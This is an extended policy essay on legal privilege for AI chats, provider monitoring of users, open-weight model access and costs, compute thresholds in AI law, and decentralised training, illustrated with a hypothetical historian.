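Courts disagree about whether legal privilege covers chats with AI. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff made Bradley Heppner, a former company chairman charged with fraud, give prosecutors 31 documents he had created with the chatbot Claude while preparing his defence. ABP Live's *Can Your ChatGPT Conversations Be Used Against You In Court?* quotes the judge as saying that no attorney-client relationship "could exist" between a user and such a platform. But *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product* (Martínez, 2026) reports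 that in June a Texas judge protected some of a litigant's ChatGPT conversations as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. The judge also held that using the tool did not by itself give up the protection. The Texas approach seems fairer to people who can't afford a lawyer and prepare their own case with a chatbot, though it would cover only chats connected with litigation.

Governments seem to request chats rarely. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, received two government demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It also received 20 demands for other account data and supplied some data in seven cases. These figures exclude private lawsuits and cases in which the company contacted the police on its own initiative.

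### What providers find by reading

The main objection to private AI is that it would stop companies from catching dangerous users by looking at their conversations. Anthropic (2025) reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a No AI Lockout page that collects statistics on account bans, repeats a figure of 1.45 million for the second half. About 52,000 users appealed and 1,700 won. The ban totals are not counts of criminals, since a ban can follow from something much less serious than a crime, and a company may spot a fake account without reading its chats.

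The threat reports are better evidence, because they describe what the users were doing. According to goargulaainews.web.app's (2026) summary of an Anthropic study, 560 of 832 banned accounts had used AI to write malware, and 54 had used it to move around inside networks they had already broken into. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. BusinessToday's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says the Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and got almost 100 articles published or syndicated.

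In several of these cases, the operators exposed themselves through the text they submitted. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running fake social media accounts who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they avoided detection. OpenAI could not have found these reports if the operators had used an enclave that kept no readable logs.

Monitoring users' conversations can also lead to an arrest, or fail to prevent a killing. In September 2026, Anthropic's systems flagged a Florida woman's statement that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. A human reviewer saw it, the company told the police, and prosecutors charged her with making a written threat. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* reports that she said she was using Claude as a diary. In Canada, OpenAI's safety team had flagged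 conversations about gun violence by the future Tumbler Ridge school shooter but did not alert the police, because it judged that they fell below its threshold. BusinessToday's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that British Columbia has since sued the company. A lower threshold might have led OpenAI to report the shooter, but it would also have sent the police to more people who were only writing down ugly thoughts.

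### Warrants, metadata and checks on the device

Defenders of encryption usually answer that the police should get a warrant for a particular suspect, which works well once there is one. In the historian's case, officers could seize her computer and, in Britain, demand her key, without anyone reading other people's conversations. But somebody has to become suspicious first, and in the influence operations the suspicion came largely from the chats. A warrant also can't make an enclave service produce text it never kept. It could only order the service to change its software to record a suspect's future questions, which raises the same problem as in Podchasov, because the same software normally serves everyone.

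Metadata is information about a conversation other than its content, such as the account, the payment, the time and the length. It is good for revealing large operations. The Chinese influence operation described in Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and large groups of accounts often share addresses or working hours. But one person asking how to culture a pathogen leaves much the same metadata as a biology student asking about yeast. Proxies also hide some metadata.

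Collecting metadata can also compromise privacy. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper could often identify the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets, an attack they named Whisper Leak. A service that kept detailed traffic records to catch criminals would be storing much of what the encryption was supposed to hide.

Software on the user's device could check each question before it is encrypted. To detect known abuse images, the software can compare a fingerprint of each picture with a list, and Anthropic already does something similar on its servers with uploaded images. A dangerous question has no standard form, so software would have to classify it by meaning, and even a good program would make many mistakes. Suppose people ask 100 million questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If the check catches 95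 of those and wrongly flags one harmless question in a thousand, it produces about 100,000 false alarms a day, or more than a thousand for each dangerous question it catches.

The mistakes would do less damage if the check could refuse requests but not report anyone. A provider could run such a check inside the enclave, where attestation would let users confirm that it sent nothing out. This seems the most promising compromise for hosted models, since it would stop many individual requests for dangerous help without showing the historian's archive to anybody. But the check would not show the provider that forty accounts belonged to one group, and a user could keep rewording a refused request without any human noticing.

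A user can delete the check on a machine she controls. The Chinese operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) used locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models alongside ChatGPT, so OpenAI could see only part of what it did. The report acknowledges that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. A government that wanted to close this gap by law would have to control which models people may keep at home or what software their computers must run, and either rule would restrict far more than encryption.

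## The right to infer: running a model

A "right to infer" could mean the freedom to run weights already on the historian's disk, to obtain weights she doesn't have, or to use a model that stays on a company's servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places model releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open. For the historian, the biggest step on that scale is from hosted to downloadable, because she can keep using a downloaded copy whatever its developer later decides, whereas a company can end her access to a hosted model.

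A right against the state would at most protect a person's freedom to obtain and run weights. Officials could not confiscate her copy or block the site she downloads from, but no developer would have to publish weights. With hosted models, the right would matter only when a government caused the loss of access. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Italians could have invoked a right to infer against that order, but not if OpenAI had decided to leave on its own.

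Weights on her own disk can also come with licence conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classifies Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as an open-weight model with restricted use. Moonshot, a Chinese company, can't switch off her copy, but it could sue a business that broke the licence.

### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used for each one. Developers often publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits. At 4 bits, a parameter takes up half a byte and can have only 16 different values, though small groups of parameters share a scaling factor that adjusts those values to the group's range. Rounding to 4 bits loses some accuracy, but usually much less than switching to a model a quarter of the size.

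| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A recent laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two gaming graphics cards |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | Two 32 GB cards, with almost no room to spare |
| 1.05 trillion, such as Mistral Large 4 | 2,100 GB | 525 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |

The model also needs memory for the intermediate results it stores for every token it processes. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 stores about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, so a 30,000-token interview takes up almost 4 GB, as much as the quantised weights. The historian's whole archive of 10 million tokens would take up 1.3 terabytes, so she would need a search program to find the relevant letters and would give the model only those.

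Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces calculation but not memory use. Their layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The router may pick different experts for the next token, so all 35 billion have to stay in memory. At 6 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 26.3 GB, according to CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 5090 32GB*, so they would fit on a 32 GB card with less than 6 GB left for everything else. The design makes the model faster because the card has to read only about 2.3 GB of weights for each token.

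She could keep the unused experts on a disk, but answers would be very slow. A model with a trillion parameters might use 32 billion of them for each token, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits. A solid-state drive that reads 10 GB per second would need 1.6 seconds per token, so a 300-token answer would take eight minutes. Ordinary computer memory is a reasonable compromise because it is several times faster than a drive and much cheaper than a graphics card's memory.

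### What the hardware costs

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, The AI Bench, a little-known hardware site, priced a complete computer with two of these cards at $8,500. It calculated that the machine would pay for itself in about 42 months if it replaced a $200-a-month Claude subscription.

That calculation seems to leave out electricity. If the machine drew one kilowatt for four hours a day at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $20 a month and the buyer would take about 47 months to break even. The subscriber would have had a stronger model throughout that time. Saving money is therefore a poor reason for most people to buy such a computer. Privacy, discussed in the previous section, and the assurance that nobody can take the model away are better reasons.

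Almost no household can run the largest models. Stored at 4 bits each, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would need seventeen 32 GB graphics cards. The cards would cost more than $40,000 at the 2025 price, and no ordinary computer has room for them.

She could rent a server instead. If each of its eight chips cost $3 an hour, a hundred hours would come to $2,400, about the price of one gaming card. This would suit someone who wanted to work through an archive only once. But the server's owner also has terms of service and could end the rental.

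The cheapest way to use a large open-weight model is usually to pay a company that already runs it. Any firm with servers can offer such a model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August 2026, 60% of the American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share among all users is probably lower because OpenRouter's customers shop around, though the figure also excludes everyone who runs a model privately.

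Open weights therefore also make hosted access more dependable. If one host closes the historian's account, she can switch to another that runs the same model. A customer of GPT-6 Astra who loses her account would have to learn how a different model behaves.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag. An open-weight model's lag is its release date minus the date a closed model first scored as well.

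Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous October, it had put the lag at three months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten five months earlier. The scores are uncertain (Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is about 148 to 159), so a one-month difference in the average lag means little.

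The choice of test can change the measured lag by months, even for a single model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On a different index, it matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 as about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old by then.

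The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI have also measured the lag in cyber skills. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks. On longer simulated attacks it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the lag grew again.

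A constant lag can also hide a growing difference in ability, because closed models gain more in four months when they improve faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index by November 2026. Globaia gives Fable 5.2's score as 174. Epoch changed its method that month, so this score isn't directly comparable with Kimi K2.6's score from April. But unless open-weight models made a similar jump in the autumn, the four-month estimate of the lag is now too low.

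Whether the lag matters depends on the job. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model has reason to care about a six-month lag, while the historian working with letters from 1840 can wait.

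### What a home computer can run

Most of the models in these comparisons are far too big for a home computer, so the lag is longer for models that run on the historian's own card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single RTX 5090 matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

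That estimate is more than a year old, and there seems to be no newer one of the same kind. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to AI engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Closed models were that capable three to six months before GLM-5.2 came out, so the forecast implies that home users would trail the best closed models by nearly two years, a longer lag than Epoch found.

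Osman also said that the hardware requirements have fallen quickly. According to AI Engineer's transcript, no local model could work properly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in mid-2025. The first model small enough to try needed at least four older gaming cards or one expensive professional card. A year later, he said, a single gaming card could run a much more capable model.

The historian wants a model to transcribe, search and compare old documents. Today's small models can do much of that, so they are probably already good enough for her. Reading her whole archive once, in pieces, with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or four to five hours on the card from the first section. A home user who wants an agent to rewrite a large program over several days would notice the lag much more.

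### When the company decides

Most people who use AI depend on a company's permission. A right to run models that limited only the state would not have restored any of the accounts Anthropic banned in 2025.

Companies also refuse service to whole countries. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing companies whose majority owners are in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. Under this policy, a Chinese-owned translation firm in Lisbon cannot become a customer even if it breaks no Portuguese law.

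Some customers can use more of a model's capabilities than others. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. An independent consultant who tests the security of small hospitals might put those capabilities to good use, but she may find it harder than a large security firm would to prove her good intentions.

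Honest users can lose access too. In June 2026 developers temporarily could not use Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, according to corsummit (2026), a small news site. GLM-5.2, released during the interruption, could do much of the same programming work.

### The case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) first set out the theory behind many of these restrictions. Under structured access, a developer lets people use an AI system without handing it over. This is meant to stop them from using the system to do harm, and from getting round the limits by changing or copying it.

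Restricting how people use a model requires two kinds of control. Developers can build use controls into the model, for example by making it refuse to write malware, or set rules about who may use it and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls, since someone who has the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer prevented. A developer can keep the weights secret, and can limit how many questions each customer may ask to make it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

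OpenAI's GPT-3 was Shevlane's main example. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as picking out keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could watch what customers did and block those who broke the rules.

Shevlane's argument for this arrangement starts from the fact that weights are both information and a tool. A developer can't publish only the harmless part of a model's abilities, whereas a doctor can share one fact from a patient's file and withhold the rest. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive, by publishing the weights without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users got no replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them all the replies, including the offensive ones.

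Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can quickly remove it, but it can't change the copies on other people's computers. Weights are also hard to confine to a chosen group. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer at first offered only hosted access. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

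Developers have tried to build limits into downloadable models, for instance by making the weights so sensitive that any further training ruins them, or by encrypting them so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle" because the user controls the machine that runs the software.

He draws a comparison with laboratories that make DNA to order. They screen each order to stop anyone from using the service to build a dangerous virus, and most researchers get what they asked for. The argument is strong for abilities that would let one bad customer do enormous damage, but much weaker for an ordinary chatbot, where most refusals prevent little harm and may hinder legitimate work.

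### The developer as gatekeeper

Shevlane discusses the objection that structured access gives the developer power over everybody else. The developer sells the service, so it has a commercial interest in who gets what, and customers have little say in its decisions. Solaiman makes the related point that values differ between cultures, for example on what sexual content is acceptable, and a filter may be unable to distinguish pornography from other nudity. A hosted model could similarly misclassify the historian's questions about a wartime massacre as approval of it.

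Closed models also limit businesses. According to Uren, Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, which required access to that model's weights.

Shevlane replies that the developer doesn't have to make the rules. A government could set them, as it sets the drinking age that shopkeepers enforce, or an independent body could run a shared platform and decide who may use each model. Governments could also require companies to let outside researchers examine their models.

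Shevlane adds that publishing weights doesn't spread power as much as people assume. He draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished a freedom to act from a power to change other people's legal position. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as she likes, but no say over how anyone else uses it. If the public wants a say, it needs institutions that can set rules, and open release makes those rules harder to enforce. Shevlane also doubts that the weak gain most from wider access, since an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on her boss, however freely available it is.

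Hohfeld's category of immunity, which means protection from someone else's power, also helps the historian's side. Once she has the weights, the developer can no longer change the model she uses, raise the price or close her account. In practice, though not in Hohfeld's strict legal sense, she is immune to its decisions. As Shevlane says, this gives her no influence over AI policy, but people value owning a house for much the same reason, even though it gives them no influence over housing policy.

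Public rules would make structured access fairer, but companies have already introduced it without them. Until legislators act, a customer would gain more from a duty to give reasons and an independent appeal than from any right against the state. A company could still deny the consultant access to Astra's strongest abilities, but it would have to tell her why, and someone outside the company could find that the refusal was wrong.

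### Laws that would reach the weights

Shevlane's proposal for government rules may worry supporters of a right to infer more than the companies do, because it would give officials control over access to models. For now, American federal law doesn't stop an ordinary person from downloading an open-weight model and running it at home. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing models, but it did not cover open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

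Some laws target models with a single criminal purpose. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing a model made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. A right to run models for lawful purposes could easily coexist with such an offence.

Bills in Congress go much further. In July 2026, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

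*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals that had appeared by early December. All of them would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal standards.

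These powers would be easier to enforce on closed models than on open-weight ones. A company that hosts a closed model can obey an order to withdraw it within minutes. To stop an open-weight model, the government would have to act before publication. Afterwards, it could order American hosts and download sites to remove the model, but it would have to search people's homes to find the remaining copies. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese developers, who don't need an American licence to publish in China. The licence requirement would therefore bind American developers but leave them free to download Chinese weights, unless Congress restricted downloading as well.

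The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply to people who acquire a model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute artificial superintelligence, and would require government authorisation to develop or distribute certain less powerful models. People outside any company could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. The historian's small model is far from superintelligence, so the bill wouldn't affect her directly. A state law like Montana's would not help the people the bill did affect, just as it would not help those affected by federal chip controls.

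The bill was still in committee this autumn. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because government is divided.

Other members of Congress want more American open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill to promote these models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The congressional report that Uren discusses also recommends that the federal government buy American open-weight models, and that their developers have a lawful way to train on the outputs of closed models.

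The leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The historian would have no personal claim to the weights, but she would probably gain more from this arrangement than from a right to infer.

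## The right to train: cost, thresholds and shared computing

The historian could fine-tune a small open-weight model on one graphics card in a day or two. Training a model to rival the strongest ones would take the same card at least tens of thousands of years. A right to train would cover both jobs, but the laws that regulate training by the amount of computation apply almost entirely to the larger one.

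### What training costs

By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Making a prediction accounts for 2 of the 6, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The other 4 come from working backwards through the model's layers to calculate how changing each parameter would change the error. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that process each token. The formula leaves out failed experiments, so a developer's real total is higher.

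Suppose nine other local historians lend her their archives, bringing the collection to 100 million tokens. Copyright and privacy law would determine whether they may train a model on other people's letters. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on all of it takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8, or 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. A good gaming card might sustain 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the job would take about 33 hours if it fitted in the card's memory. At one kilowatt and 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost less than $6.

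The same card would need about 7,900 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on developers. To reach it in 100 days, she would need about 29,000 cards. At $2,500 each, they would cost more than $70 million, excluding a building and electricity.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning needs much more memory than running a model. A common set-up uses 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error), 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that smooth out the changes. For 8 billion parameters that comes to 128 GB, four times the memory of an RTX 5090.

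Low-rank adapters, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoid most of this. A model stores its parameters in large grids called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million parameters. The adapter leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + B × A. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they have about 131,000 parameters, less than 1% as many as W. Training changes only A and B, so only they need gradients and running averages. The adapter's rank in this example is 16. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but uses more memory.

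Rank-16 adapters on all the matrices in the layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model add about 42 million parameters, which take up less than 0.7 GB including their gradients and optimiser state. The unchanged weights take up 16 GB, or 4 GB after quantisation to 4 bits. The job then fits on a 32 GB card with room for intermediate results. It also takes about a third less calculation, because the software doesn't need gradients for the unchanged weights. Recalculating intermediate results that didn't fit in memory often uses up that saving, so 33 hours is still a fair estimate.

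The finished adapter is a file of about 84 megabytes, which the historian can send to anyone who has the same base model. Adapters work well for teaching a model a dialect or a clerk's abbreviations. They are usually worse than full fine-tuning for teaching it many new facts, but she can supply those through her search program.

### The thresholds in law

Most compute thresholds trigger duties to report, test or publish, and none of those below requires a developer to get official approval before training a model. The last column shows how long the historian's card would take to reach each threshold.

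| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main duties | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded in January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | 79,000 years, or 79 years |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | About 10^23 FLOP | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | 79 years |
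| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | 7,900 years |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an auditor every year | 79,000 years |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force | 10^26 operations | Publish information about new models, report critical safety incidents | 79,000 years |
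| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | 79,000 years |

President Biden's order also required anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. The threshold was a combined theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, across machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

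The European figure of 10^23 comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 and applies to models that can generate text, or images and video from text. Both European tiers mainly concern people who put a model on the EU market, so they have little effect on someone who trains a model for her own use. Developers of open-source models can skip much of the documentation unless their models pose a systemic risk.

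Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model, with the legal duties that brings, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The historians would have to use 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP before the rule applied to them, which is 50,000 times what their project needs.

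SB 1047 would have gone further than the laws that California and New York later adopted. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It would also have covered anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model. Among prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Critics said it would strengthen the largest companies and harm small ones, though OpenAI also opposed it.

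The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. His argument is nearly the opposite of the right-to-compute campaigners', since a law that met his objection might well have covered more people.

Its successor, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The act keeps the 10^26 threshold, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to use the same definitions, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives 15 days.

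### Do the thresholds restrict individuals?

None of these thresholds restricts the ten historians. Their project would need about 20,000 times as much computation to reach the EU's lower tier and 20 million times as much to reach California's threshold. Someone who could reach 10^26 FLOP within a few months would control tens of thousands of specialised chips, and it would be odd to call her a private individual exercising a personal freedom.

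Barkley and Chinault worry that a government that has set a threshold can later lower it. How easily it can do so varies. The European Commission may amend the 10^25 figure itself, although Parliament or the member states can block the change. In California, a state department recommends updates, but the legislature has to pass them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027 onward, but the $100 million condition would have stayed in the statute, so the agency could not have used that power to regulate hobbyists.

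The cut would also have to be enormous. If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold a hundredfold, one gaming card would still need 79 years to reach it. To cover the historians, the EU would have to divide the threshold by two million, and the new rule would then apply to a vast number of university and business projects. A legislature could do this, but people would almost certainly notice.

Another worry is that the existing thresholds will cover more people as training gets cheaper, and cheaper hardware does have this effect. If the computing speed that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, then by the mid-2030s a university department that can afford 1,000 cards today will be able to reach 10^25 FLOP in about a year. An individual who can afford one card would have to wait more than thirty years to do the same.

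Better training methods have the opposite effect, because developers need fewer FLOP for an equally capable model. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that dangerous models may therefore fall below thresholds meant to catch them. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months (plausible range 5 to 13 months). At the central rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take about 7 × 10^22 in 2029, which is below even the EU's lower tier.

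The two worries are stronger together. Better methods give legislators a reason to lower a threshold, though they don't make a fixed threshold apply to anyone new. They may already have given legislators that reason in biology. Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. This took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the 10^23 threshold in Biden's order. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the non-profit's own DNA model is competitive with Evo 2 but took about 1,980 times fewer FLOP to train.

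If that is right, the smaller model took about 10^21 FLOP, and the historian's card could have trained it in less than a year. Open Athena made the comparison itself, and it may not hold for every task. But to keep track of models as capable as Evo 2, a government would have to lower the old biological threshold about a hundredfold, and the rule would then apply to a patient hobbyist. In this one field, the campaigners' fear seems realistic. Legislators could spare the hobbyist by adding a test of cost or revenue, as California did for its heavier duties, but the rule would then miss dangerous models that were cheap to train.

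Thresholds can also affect people whose own training falls far below them. The historians depend on a developer to publish the weights they start from, and a developer with more legal duties may decide not to publish them, or to publish them only in some places. Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models gives no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier blamed the unpredictability of European regulation in general, so compute thresholds were probably at most a small part of its reasons. Still, for anyone who wants to protect fine-tuning, rules on publishing weights deserve as much attention as rules on training.

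### Training on many separate machines

A person who can't buy 29,000 cards might borrow other people's. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading a training run across locations. In distributed training, one organisation uses several of its own sites, usually because no single site has enough electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible run of this kind across a dozen sites using 10 gigawatts, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Supporters of a right to train are mostly interested in decentralised training, in which many independent people contribute machines over the internet.

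Shared training is difficult because the machines have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest method, called data parallelism, every machine holds a copy of the model and processes different text. Each machine calculates a gradient for every parameter, then the machines average their gradients, update the model and repeat. Chips in a data centre do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

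Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across machines that exchange gradients for every update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed. At that speed, machines training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would need about 8 days to exchange the gradients for one update. The whole run needs about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

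One remedy is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of machines makes up to 500 updates before comparing results with the others, which cuts the traffic 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. Efficiency falls as more groups join. Going from one group to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result.

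Another remedy is to send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each machine divided the parameters into groups of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each group, rounded to 2 bits. Recording the position of each change took another 12 bits, so each group needed 64 × 14, or 896 bits. Sending every change as a full 32-bit number would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each machine kept the changes it had not sent and added them to the next round, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. Participants calculated for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results.

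Both remedies still require every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into seven stages, so that each contributor's card holds only one. The cards must pass the intermediate results for every token from stage to stage. Uncompressed, the results for 4,096 tokens would total about 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. *Agora* restricts these results to a small set of directions that all the stages share, so a card can send a short list of coordinates instead of the full 5,120 numbers per token. This reduces the traffic about a hundredfold. Cards that hold copies of the same stage occasionally average a small random sample of their parameters in the background to keep the copies similar.

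*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method intended to remove the dependence between stages entirely. Normally, the correction for an early layer has to come back through every later layer, so a machine with the early layers must wait for the rest. BlockTrain gives each block of layers a local objective, a task it can train on alone. The software adds random noise to the correct next piece of text, represented as a list of numbers, and the block learns to recover the right answer from the noisy version and the preceding text. Some blocks train with heavy noise and others with light noise. To produce text, the assembled model starts with pure noise and passes it through the blocks in order, from those trained with the heaviest noise to those trained with the lightest.

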